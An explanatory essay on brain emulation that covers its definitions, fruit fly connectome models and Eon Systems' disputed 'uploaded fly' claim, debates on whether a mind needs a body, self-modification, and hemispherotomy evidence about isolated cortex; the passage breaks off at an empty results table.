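# Brain emulation without a body, and whether an emulated mind could redesign itself

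## What a brain emulation is, and the two questions about it

A brain emulation is a computer model that matches a brain's outputs by reproducing the internal causal dynamics behind them, at a chosen level of detail. Neuroscientists want such models mainly for studying how perception and memory arise in neural circuits, or for testing treatments before patients receive them. A more speculative use is often called "uploading". *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers scanning one person's brain so closely that software built from the scan would behave much as that brain did. The person might then outlive their body.

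Brain emulation raises two questions. Would an emulation still have a mind, or be one, without a living body? And could an emulated person knowingly redesign their own thinking, since software can be edited in ways that brain tissue cannot? Nobody has emulated a human brain, so the evidence on both questions is indirect. It comes from models of small animals, patients with disconnected or damaged nervous systems, people who train their own brain activity, and philosophical argument.

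### From living tissue to a running model

Brains work largely through neurons and synapses. Neurons are cells that carry electrical signals, and synapses are the junctions where one neuron acts on another, mostly by releasing a chemical. A typical neuron adds up its input, and when its voltage crosses a threshold, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels on to other cells.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, divides the work into three steps. The first is recording activity in a living brain. Electrodes detect individual spikes, but from a few thousand neurons at most. Fluorescent indicators cover far more neurons but usually respond too slowly to show single spikes. Researchers can also use light to switch chosen neurons on or off and watch how the others react.

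Mapping the structure comes next, and it destroys the brain. Technicians fix the dead tissue chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick and image each one under an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its errors. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. A person emulated this way would have no living brain by the time the model ran.

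The last step is to build the model. Modellers write equations for neurons and synapses, connect them according to the map, and adjust the unknown quantities until the model's activity resembles the recordings. They can then test the model against recordings they did not use to adjust it, or connect it to a simulated or robotic body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

The recordings matter because a wiring map doesn't fully show how signals travel between neurons. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers stimulated neurons in the head of the worm *C. elegans* and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often flowed differently from what researchers would expect from the anatomy, because some signals travel outside the synapses.

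Researchers have not settled how much detail the equations need. One of the simplest models, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, treats the cell as a single point. Incoming current raises a voltage, the voltage leaks back towards its resting level, and at the threshold the neuron spikes and resets. Simulating one millisecond of this takes about 4 to 40 arithmetic operations. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions through channels in the cell membrane, can take more than a thousand. For a whole human brain, Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on the level of detail, and the range is that wide mostly because we don't know which parts of the biology matter.

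### Emulation and simulation

In ordinary speech any computer model is a simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom use the word more narrowly: a simulation mimics outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal causes that produce them. They give a formal version. Let a system have a state x that changes from one moment to the next according to some rule f, under inputs I, and let another rule g turn the state into outputs O:

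x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from a matching state and gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within a tolerance. The simulation is also an emulation if the states of the two systems can be paired one to one so that F is the same rule as f. Under such a pairing, the two systems can be made of quite different materials. The condition on F excludes a model whose inner workings are wrong but whose output rule G compensates for the errors.

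This definition is hard to apply to a brain because even a three-neuron circuit can behave chaotically, so tiny differences in the starting state grow until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, in which the model's errors stay below the noise already present in the brain. The emulation would then behave in a way the original could have, though probably not as it actually did.

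Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the same distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would reach the stored trace of the memory, or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so a model can't recover the rest, however well it imitates the text. The contrast is not quite this sharp, since people also invent memories without knowing it, and a faithful emulation would sometimes do the same. But it would do so for the same reasons the writer would, which is what the definition is meant to capture.

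Emulation is easily confused with simulation. In *Misbehaving Machines*, a philosophical essay on the 2008 roadmap, Shores (2011) describes a brain and its emulation as black boxes in which only the pattern of input and output matters. That description fits Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of a simulation.

What must a model contain before it qualifies? Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online edition of their survey, list the requirements for a "minimal brain emulation". It must

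- cover approximately all the brain's neurons,
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses,
- represent a diversity of cell types,
- use at least point neurons, and
- run at the timescale of neuronal spiking.

A model that meets the list is only a candidate; how closely its predictions match the animal is measured separately. The list requires neither a body nor plasticity, the lasting change in neurons or their connections that activity causes. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a companion piece for lay readers, Schons (2025) sets a higher standard, which he calls "biologically faithful" emulation. It requires neurons with several compartments, interacting chemical signalling systems, full growth and pruning of connections, and a virtual body. A model could meet the lower standard and still be unable to learn or to act on anything, so calling it an "emulation" does little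 to answer either question.

### Worms, flies, mice and humans

Complete wiring maps exist only for very small animals, and no one has recorded any animal's entire brain at the level of single neurons. The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at synaptic resolution | Largest share of neurons recorded together, cell by cell |
|---|---|---|---|
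| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | whole nervous system, several individuals | about 50% |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | whole brain | about 1% |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 mm³ of visual cortex | 1–2% |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | close to 0% |

The worm's wiring diagram dates from 1986, but no one has yet built a convincing digital worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer-driven project that began in 2011, built a model in which simulated neurons moved a simulated body but received little feedback from it. BAAIWorm (2024) added this feedback. It connects 136 model neurons, fewer than half the number in the worm, to a body with 96 muscles. The model reproduces one behaviour, zigzagging towards a chemical attractant much as a real worm does.

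Whole-brain models of the fruit fly reproduce some known circuits for feeding and grooming. Mouse models cover only parts of the brain. One represents about 52,000 neurons of visual cortex, with connections that its makers inferred from several datasets because no complete map was available. Human-scale work has so far tested computers more than it has modelled any person's brain. Schons describes a simulation of a basic human-sized network that used about 14,000 graphics processors and ran 120 times slower than real time. In the single cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers have mapped, they fully proofread only 104 of roughly 16,000 cells.

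Forecasts are more hopeful. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the survey for potential funders, predicts emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and names experimental data as the main obstacle. In *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026), written for the Allen Institute, a neuroscience centre in Seattle, Muir expects that scientists could re-create a small animal's brain function in the next several years and that human emulation might come within our lifetime. Both sources are from institutions that do or promote this work. The small-animal forecasts at least rest on maps and recordings that people are now making, but the human forecast has to assume a way around the physical limits on recording large brains.

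### What an emulation might preserve

"Preserving a mind" can mean three things. The most accessible is preserving cognitive function, so that the emulation perceives, remembers, reasons and acts as the original did. Researchers can measure this at least partly. For example, ZAPBench, a benchmark for models of the larval zebrafish brain, gives a model ten seconds of recorded activity from more than 70,000 neurons and scores its forecast of the next thirty seconds.

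An emulation might answer every question as the original person would and still not be conscious, or it might have experiences that nobody could verify from outside. Sandberg and Bostrom reserve the term "mind emulation" for a brain emulation that is detailed and correct enough to produce the phenomenological effects of a mind, but their definition does not include a way to test for those effects. Functionalists would expect a sufficiently exact emulation to be conscious, because they hold that a mind is defined by how its parts interact, whatever the parts are made of. Biological naturalists would not, because they hold that consciousness depends on properties of living matter that computation alone does not reproduce.

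The question of personal identity is whether the emulation would be the same person as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom use "person emulation" to mean the emulation of one particular mind. Shores points to a further level in their scheme, at which the emulation continues the original mind, either as literally the same person or as a surviving successor. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Shores quotes, thought that only the pattern of activity mattered: "If the process is preserved, I am preserved." Shores doubts that the pattern would stay the same for long, arguing that a replica would drift away from its original. Two emulations from one scan could both be conscious and remember the same childhood, but they could hardly both be the same person as the one who was scanned, since they would not be the same person as each other.

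The technical literature mostly leaves out consciousness and identity. Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop avoided theory of mind and identity, and Zanichelli and colleagues state in their preface that they do not address consciousness or the preservation of personality. Their findings concern cognitive function, so claims about consciousness or the preservation of personality need other support.

### Two ways of needing a body

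Embodiment is the two-way coupling of a brain, or a model of one, to a living, robotic or simulated body. Saying that a mind needs a body can mean either of two things. The dependence may be causal, meaning that the body provides inputs or support that something else could in principle supply, as a lamp can replace sunlight for a houseplant. Or it may be constitutive, meaning that bodily processes are part of what the mind is, as hands are part of what a handshake is, so no substitute input could replace them.

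Hunger illustrates the difference between causal and constitutive dependence on the body. The brain senses the state of the body, including heartbeat, breathing and an empty stomach, a process called interoception. If hunger depends on the stomach only causally, the right signals would make an emulation hungry without a stomach. If the dependence is constitutive, those signals would leave out part of the hunger. A functionalist could still reply that the stomach can be emulated too. Only someone who also holds that the processes must be living ones would rule that out.

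Zanichelli and colleagues collect arguments on whether a faithful emulation requires a body, and they separate the need for some body from the need for the original one. The argument for some body is that people and animals that lose sensory input or movement often develop functional deficits, which suggests that a brain needs continuing interaction to stay stable. One argument for the original body is that a person's learned movements fit their limb length, weight distribution and muscle properties. Part of that adjustment sits in the spinal cord, outside the brain, so the skills might fail in a generic body. Another is that hormones and metabolism continually shape mood, drive and temperament, so an emulation without that chemistry might lack something the person would regard as essential to themselves.

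Other writers instead locate identity in long-term memory and personality, which they think the brain's structure encodes, and treat hormonal states as passing influences. People lose limbs, receive new organs and hear through cochlear implants without becoming someone else. The brain also has orderly maps of the senses and muscles, where engineers could connect artificial inputs and outputs. On this view, a simulated body is adequate if it provides a working feedback loop with an environment and the emulation can adapt to it.

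The second set of arguments is stronger on whether an emulation needs its exact original body, but even on those arguments it needs a body of some kind. The examples of lost limbs and replaced organs don't show that a person could lose the whole body at once, because each patient loses one part while the rest of a living body keeps working. The proviso about adapting also adds a substantial requirement, plasticity, which the minimal criteria leave out.

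Nearly all of these considerations, on both sides, concern causal dependence. A good enough simulation might fix deprivation, badly fitting limbs and missing hormones. Zanichelli and colleagues hope that experiments with better simulated bodies will settle the debate, which is reasonable for cognitive function. But such experiments could not show whether a living body is part of what consciousness is, because an emulation that behaved perfectly would be compatible with either answer.

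### Learning, self-modification and doing it consciously

A mind's cognitive architecture is the lasting organisation of memory, attention, learning and motivation within which particular thoughts occur. Self-modification is a deliberate change that a mind makes to its own architecture. Learning a fact or a skill does not count. Learning to ride a bicycle alters a person's synapses, but the person still remembers and pays attention much as before.

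Models of synapses show the difference between learning and self-redesign. Under a common rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse grows stronger when the sending neuron fires some tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker when the order is reversed. When an emulated person learned a new word, this rule would change the strengths of many synapses. If they lengthened the rule's time window or switched off the weakening, they would change how all their later learning worked. The line between learning and self-redesign is not sharp, since years of meditation may alter how attention works without any direct editing of the brain.

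The word "consciously" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a person intends a change, understands its mechanism, or experiences it as it happens, and ordinary medicine shows that these can occur separately. A patient who takes an antidepressant intends to feel different, usually without knowing how the drug works. A neurosurgeon who has brain surgery under general anaesthetic may understand the procedure thoroughly but experience none of it. Someone whose temper shortens in the months after a head injury may experience the whole change without intending it.

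An emulated person would not understand their own software just by having access to it. Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that engineers could emulate a brain from low-level data and local rules alone, without knowing how these give rise to intelligence or consciousness. If they are right, an emulated person could read every number in their own brain without knowing which ones to change. Shores raises the possibility that they are wrong. If the brain's levels of organisation work only in concert, as Todd Feinberg argues, copying the lowest level may not be enough to produce a mind. In that case, engineers would need to understand something about how the brain gives rise to a mind before they could emulate a person.

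Whether an emulated person would experience the transition depends on how the edit is made. If an operator pauses the program, alters it and restarts it, the person experiences nothing between the pause and the restart. If the emulation changes gradually while running, the person could experience the change, provided that the emulation is conscious at all. Some emulations might also leave the person with no lasting memory of having decided on the change. Zanichelli and colleagues leave long-term plasticity out of their computing estimates, and they note that emulations of that sort could not form new memories.

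## Fruit fly brains simulated with and without a body

The fruit fly's brain is the largest that anyone has mapped completely, and modellers have used the map to simulate it both on its own and attached to a simulated body. These simulations are the closest anyone has come to directly testing what a brain model gains from a body, though they address only causal dependence.

### A brain model with no body

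*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of 127,400 neurons built from FlyWire, a wiring map of an adult female fly's brain. The model has no muscles or surroundings. The experimenters pick some sensory neurons, make them fire at a chosen rate for one simulated second, and record which other neurons respond.

Every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit that obeys two equations:

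dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T,  dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage and V_rest its resting level, −52 mV. The input arriving through synapses is g, also in millivolts. It pulls the voltage away from rest with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds, and it fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. If v reaches −45 mV, the neuron spikes, returns to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to reach the neurons downstream, where it changes g by an amount w:

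w = number of synapses × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 mV

The synapse count comes from the map. The sign comes from separate software that predicts, from the microscope images, which transmitter a neuron releases. Neurons that release GABA or glutamate get −1 and all others get +1. The last number is the same for every synapse in the brain and is the only value the team tuned. They set it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive one feeding motor neuron at about 80% of its maximum rate.

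If a neuron at rest receives one spike from an excitatory neuron that has 200 synapses onto it, w is 200 × 0.275, or 55 mV. In a rough calculation with one-millisecond steps, the voltage v changes at each step by a twentieth of (g − (v − V_rest)), and g then loses a fifth of its value.

| Milliseconds after the spike arrives | Input g (mV) | Voltage v (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0 | −52.0 |
| 1 | 44.0 | −49.3 |
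| 2 | 35.2 | −47.2 |
| 3 | 28.2 | −45.7 |
| 4 | 22.5 | −44.6 |

At the fourth step the voltage has passed −45 mV, so the neuron spikes. With only 100 synapses, the voltage would rise half as far, peaking less than 5 mV above rest before falling back. The neuron would then not spike unless more input came soon. An inhibitory neuron would push the voltage down. But no neuron in this model fires without input, so inhibiting a resting neuron has no effect on the rest of the network.

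### Tests on feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment, and researchers used it as the model's main output because they can see that movement in a live fly. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the head in the simulation, MN9 fired, and it fired more strongly on the opposite side. This fits the behaviour of real flies, which bend the proboscis towards the food. The response depended on the particular wiring, since MN9 fired in every run with the real connection strengths but in only 1 run out of 100 when the team shuffled them at random.

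Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger the movement. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight could trigger MN9. The model did less well at predicting which types are necessary for feeding. Experiments had shown that five of the ten were necessary, and the model correctly predicted three of those.

Predictions about things nobody had tested are harder to get right by luck. Earlier work had linked taste neurons that carry a receptor called Ir94e to an attraction to low salt. The model predicted that these neurons would instead suppress feeding, except when the sugar signal was strong. Shiu and colleagues then activated the neurons with light in live flies. Fewer flies extended the proboscis to a weak sugar solution, but flies still responded to a strong one.

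Grooming was a more independent test, because the team had tuned the global constant on feeding. When something disturbs a fly's antennae, touch-sensitive neurons in them make the fly brush its antennae with its forelegs. Two groups of these neurons, JO-CE and JO-F, connect directly through 103 and 78 synapses, respectively, to aBN1, a cell that helps start the brushing. The model predicted that only JO-CE would strongly excite aBN1, although the synapse counts alone suggest that both groups would excite it. Recordings from live flies matched the prediction. In the model, JO-F has a weaker effect because it also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1. No one has yet tested that explanation in a real fly.

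The model missed the roles of two cell types in feeding, Usnea and Phantom. Live flies need Usnea to feed normally. When the team blocked an enzyme that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, which are slower chemical messengers, feeding suffered much as it does when Usnea is silenced. The model contains no neuropeptides. Phantom triggers feeding in live flies, perhaps by silencing another inhibitory cell, but that cell is already silent in the model, so Phantom can't affect feeding this way.

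### The figures of 91 and 95 per cent

Press accounts of fly emulation often give an accuracy figure. Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026) reports that Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, claimed 91% behavioural accuracy for his company's simulated fly. Eon's launch text, reproduced in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, says the 2024 brain model predicted "motor behavior at 95% accuracy", and Futurism repeated the 95% figure.

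Both figures appear to come from tests of the model without a body. Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of its predictions with results from real flies, and 91% agreed. Most of the 164 seem to have been tested in one experiment, in which the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron in turn and noted whether the fly lifted its proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause the movement, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. This is probably the source of the higher figure, although Shiu and colleagues never state it as the model's accuracy.

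Most neuron types in that experiment caused no visible movement, so a high score was easy to get. Predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106 types, or 87%. Stronger evidence for the model is that it found 10 of the 14 types that do cause the movement, with one false alarm. Without this experiment, agreement on the remaining predictions drops to 84%.

Each prediction is about a particular neuron or pathway. For instance, it might be about whether a cell responds to water, or whether silencing that cell weakens feeding. The figures therefore don't measure how a simulated fly behaves. Eon's technical account of its simulated fly with a body includes no comparable test.

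### What the map leaves out

Neuroscientist Patrick Mineault's blog post *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) lists some of what a connectome omits: the exact strength of a synapse, the current it passes, its delay, and the electrical properties of each neuron. Shiu and colleagues filled these gaps with values that are the same across the whole brain. They also had to leave out gap junctions, direct electrical links between neurons, because the microscope images do not show them.

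The results hold despite some of these simplifications. When the team raised or lowered the global constant by 30%, adjusting the sensory input to compensate, accuracy stayed at 85% or above. Changing the strength of inhibition by half made even less difference. Whether a connection excites or inhibits matters more. Glutamate can do either in flies, and the map does not show which it does at a given synapse. When the team treated it as excitatory throughout, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false alarm rate in the activation experiment rose from 1% to 16%.

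The model also has no hunger. In a real fly, hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and on some of the cells they contact, so the same wiring responds differently before and after a meal. In the model, the experimenters choose how fast the sugar-sensing neurons fire, whereas in the animal this depends on the state of the body.

### Eon's simulated fly

Eon Systems attached this brain model to a body in March 2026. According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, the company announced the result in three posts on 7, 8 and 10 March. In a video of the result, a fly walks across sand towards slices of banana, stops to clean itself, walks on and eats.

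The last post, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), explains how the system works. The body is NeuroMechFly, a simulation with 87 joints, which university researchers had already built from X-ray scans of a real fly. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. For example, sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates the touch neurons of the antennae. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads the activity of a few output neurons, turns it into simple commands, and lets the body move for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses next.

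Most of these outputs are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body. A real fly has more than a thousand of them, but Eon's demonstration used only a handful, and the details of each movement came from elsewhere.

| Behaviour | Output read from the brain model | Supplied by the body's controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Walking forward | oDN1 sets the speed | Coordination of the six legs |
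| Turning | DNa01 and DNa02 set the direction | Changes in how the legs step |
| Grooming | Antennal descending neurons start it | The brushing movements |
| Feeding | MN9 starts it | The feeding movements |

Engineers had trained the body's controllers beforehand to imitate real flies. The walking controller is a slightly modified version of one that came with NeuroMechFly. Eon's team also chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body, for example how much turning a given firing rate produces. They compare this to driving, where you can predict the car's path from the positions of the steering wheel and pedals without modelling the engine. The comparison is fair, but it implies that the brain model is not moving the legs. The video also shows a lot of activity in the visual system, which Eon calls "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

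Eon released less than its announcement suggested. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported at the time that the company had put the code for the brain model online, but not the code connecting it to the body, which was the new part. Accounts of that connection differ. Eon describes hand-chosen settings and controllers trained by imitation, but *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, from the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, says the company used deep reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the code.

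### The claim of an uploaded fly

Andregg wrote on 8 March, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." His co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called the result "a copy of a biological brain". Andregg also said he thought the fly was conscious in a limited way, since it could smell and taste. He seems to have meant only that the model responds to signals labelled as smells and tastes. The model is far from a perfect functional copy, and even a perfect one might not be conscious.

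Critics replied within two weeks in the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. They pointed out that in a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn commands from the brain into leg movements. Eon's fly has none of them. The critics argued that replacing the whole brain model with a short script (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. The brain emulation foundation Carboncopies also rejected the claim, in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, and asked for agreed standards of validation.

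In his defence, Andregg argued that uploading comes in degrees. The critics answered that, if so, the 2024 brain model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body, and so was any other model that uses a real brain's wiring. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 work and is now Eon's head of engineering, conceded to The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and said he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". The brain model's neurons differ only in their wiring and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons, so it arguably fails even the minimal criteria for an emulation, which require a diversity of cell types.

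In September 2026, after hobbyists released new videos of fly connectomes playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber, Mineault responded that "we have not uploaded flies, virtual fly brains are not conscious". The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration had admitted that it was overtrained on a single track and did not work on others. Other hobbyists had trained a flexible control program on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome itself during training, and Mineault thinks the wiring is irrelevant in such cases. His criticism of trained control programs also applies to Eon's fly, but his criticism of retrained wiring does not, because Eon used the 2024 brain model without retraining it.

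### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) tested how much a trained controller can mask. They attached a simulated fly body to the wrong brain, using the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. They randomly connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. A separate artificial network learned to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's leg joints. The team trained this network by reinforcement learning to copy the recorded steps of real flies, and left the worm's connections unchanged.

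The hybrid walked very realistically. But worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total, so nearly all the skill must have been in the trained network. Anyone who saw only the walking, with a display of flickering neurons beside it, could easily have thought the brain was controlling it.

Brunton and colleagues also say that a randomly connected network would have done just as well. They did not test this, as a reviewer noted in the public reviews that the journal eLife published with *The digital sphinx*. Another reviewer observed that worms also move rhythmically, so the trained network may have been using a rhythm from the worm's wiring. Both points are fair, but neither changes the main lesson that realistic movement is not evidence that the brain model is right.

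Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that any random network might have made Eon's fly walk just as well. That is plausible for walking, because the controllers supply the whole gait. I would expect a random network to do worse at feeding, because MN9 almost never fired after Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths. Eon could test this by shuffling the connection strengths in its simulated fly's brain and checking which behaviours remain.

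BAAIWorm, a closed-loop worm model from 2024, pairs a worm's neural network with a worm's body. It sets connection strengths from synapse counts and transmitter types, and Brunton's team later did the same for a simulated fly. The simulated worm zigzags towards food, and the simulated fly walks. BAAIWorm is the more believable of the two, but the zigzagging alone doesn't make it so. A stronger test is to remove a neuron from the model and see whether a real worm without that neuron loses the same ability.

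### The nerve cord

Eon's controllers replaced parts of the nervous system as well as the body. The Transmitter's *Long sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* describes how a team including John Tuthill, who also worked on the sphinx, used a model of the nerve cord's wiring to find a three-neuron circuit that produces the rhythm for walking. Other clusters of nerve-cord neurons form local loops, rather like reflexes, that control walking, feeding and grooming, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior new embodied connectome reveals*. An emulation that includes only the brain lacks these circuits, so its makers have to replace them with something else.

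Researchers can now include the nerve cord. The hobbyists of September 2026 were using Janelia's newly released connectome of a male fly, which covers about 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord. Mineault thinks the nerve cord could transform simulation because it contains the pathways that carry commands to the body and sensations back, but he says that running a complete loop through an unaltered connectome is still a research problem. In November 2026 Janelia showed a simulated body whose muscles its researchers had matched to motor neurons. They trained part of the system by machine learning, and the work has not been peer reviewed. Matching the muscles leaves one fewer place where a controller could stand in for missing neurons. The trained part still needs the sphinx's test, which means putting in the wrong network and seeing whether the fly moves just as well.

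### What the body contributes

A body lets the brain's output change its next input. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers fixed the sensory signal in advance, so nothing MN9 did could alter it. When Eon's fly turns, it meets different taste cues, which affect its next turn. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026), a review by two of the researchers behind NeuroMechFly, describes a second benefit. By replaying a real animal's recorded movements in a simulated body, researchers can estimate forces and sensory feedback that they could not measure directly, and then give a brain model more realistic input. But the simulated bodies are also incomplete, and modellers often leave muscle strength as a free setting because it is hard to measure.

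The Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes experiments showing that flies can coordinate antennal grooming without sensory feedback, which suggests that central circuits largely plan the movement in advance. This may partly explain why a model with no body could predict so much about grooming. Finding food is different because each step depends on where the last one led.

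A model of a fly's brain can produce brief, well-defined responses without a body if someone supplies the right signals. The evidence doesn't cover a brain running for hours with nothing attached. Without input, no neurons fire in the 2024 model, but only because every neuron's resting activity is set to zero. Real neurons often fire spontaneously, so we can't infer from this what an isolated brain would do.

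### Fixed connections

Running the 2024 model changes only the voltages v and the inputs g, while the connection strengths w stay fixed. Once activity stops, g fades within tens of milliseconds and v returns to rest soon afterwards, so the model returns to its starting state. If its sugar-sensing neurons are stimulated a thousand times, the last response will be the same as the first, apart from random variation in the input.

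Adding a body does not enable the simulated brain to learn or redesign itself. The movements of Eon's fly change what reaches its brain but not how the brain responds, and Eon lists plasticity and learning among the things largely missing. Engineers did train the body's controllers, but they finished before the fly began moving. A plasticity rule would let the model learn where the banana is. To redesign how it learns, the model would also have to represent its own connections and be able to change them, and at present only the programmers can do either. For example, Shiu and colleagues changed how the whole brain worked by halving the strength of every inhibitory synapse, and the model had no way to detect the change.

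## Brain hemispheres disconnected by epilepsy surgery

Epilepsy surgery offers more direct evidence of what a living brain does when no signals reach it than the fly models, which reveal little because their neurons stay silent unless someone stimulates them. In some patients, surgeons disconnect one hemisphere but leave it in the skull, where it stays alive for years while the patient thinks, speaks and moves with the other.

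### What the surgeon cuts

Hemispherotomy is an operation for severe epilepsy that starts in one damaged hemisphere and does not respond to drugs. Most patients are children. The damage often comes from a stroke around birth or a malformation of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The surgeon cuts the fibres that connect the damaged cortex to the opposite hemisphere and to deeper structures, so that seizures can no longer spread. These deeper structures include the thalamus, which passes most sensory signals on to the cortex, and the brainstem, whose arousal systems keep the cortex awake. Surgeons can also remove the hemisphere, but disconnecting it causes fewer complications.

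The blood vessels remain, so the isolated cortex still receives oxygen, nutrients and hormones. But signals from the eyes, skin and internal organs can't reach it, and it can't control any muscles. It can't report anything, because speaking and pointing need muscles and no fibres remain to carry a message to the other hemisphere. If you ask the patient how they feel, the answer comes from the connected hemisphere. In some patients, though, fibres that carry smell still reach the isolated cortex. *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) mentions that a few links through the hypothalamus and the crossing of the optic nerves may also survive.

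### Islands of awareness

Bayne and colleagues define an island of awareness as a stream of consciousness that is not shaped by input from the body or the world and cannot be expressed through movement. They suggest looking for one in isolated hemispheres, whole brains kept alive by machines, and organoids, which are small brain-like structures grown from stem cells.

The idea that an isolated hemisphere might be conscious is not far-fetched, since people remain conscious after surgeons remove one hemisphere. People also have experiences while largely cut off from their surroundings, for instance in dreams or under ketamine, an anaesthetic that can cause vivid hallucinations. They can describe those experiences afterwards, but an isolated hemisphere never can. "Split-brain" patients are a different case, because surgeons cut the connection between their hemispheres but leave each one linked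 to the body.

Theories of consciousness disagree about whether islands are possible. Externalists hold that the physical basis of consciousness extends into the body and its surroundings (a form of constitutive dependence), so they are unlikely to accept islands. Internalists place that basis entirely in the brain and accept that islands could exist, but their theories set different conditions. Global workspace theory requires activity to spread suddenly through frontal and parietal circuits or their equivalents. In integrated information theory, consciousness comes in degrees that depend on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. A confirmed island would count against externalism, but an unconscious hemisphere would not confirm externalism, because internalists could answer that the hemisphere had the wrong kind of activity.

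If the disconnected hemisphere is conscious, its experiences might belong to a second subject, whose interests could differ from those of the person who talks to the doctors. Or the patient might be one subject with two streams of experience, one of which they could never report. Bayne and colleagues leave this question open.

### Ten children, before and after surgery

*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro, Bayne, Seth, Massimini and colleagues, 2025) compares the electrical activity of the cortex before and after disconnection in ten awake children. Surgeons in Milan disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children, and the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes of one hemisphere in the other three.

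The hospital had recorded an electroencephalogram (EEG) of each child within the year before surgery and another 7 to 35 months after it. In an EEG, electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined activity of many neurons. The children were 2 to 11 years old at the first recording. They rested, opening and closing their eyes, and some of the younger ones watched cartoons. A neurologist cut out every stretch with epileptic discharges, which left about 4 to 13 minutes of each recording.

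The team measured two things. One was slow-wave power, the strength of fluctuations between 0.5 and 2 cycles per second (Hz). Large waves of about 1 Hz are typical of deep sleep. The other was the spectral exponent, which describes the balance between slow and fast activity. In an EEG, power P generally falls as frequency f rises, and if both are plotted on logarithmic scales the fall is close to a straight line:

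log P(f) = c + β log f

The constant c reflects the overall strength of the signal, and the slope β is the spectral exponent. Power at 10 Hz is a tenth of power at 1 Hz if β is −1, and a hundredth if β is −2. A more negative exponent means that slow activity dominates more. Colombo and colleagues fitted the line between 0.5 and 20 Hz, after leaving out peaks from regular rhythms. Because the exponent measures the balance between slow and fast activity, it depends less than slow-wave power on how much tissue lies under the electrodes.

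Earlier research had also tested the exponent on people whose state was known. It separates waking from deep sleep and most deep anaesthesia, and it stays close to waking values in people who dream under ketamine, even though they are unresponsive.

The table gives the number of children who showed each difference. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect.

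| Comparison | More slow-wave power | More negative spectral exponent |
|---|---|---|
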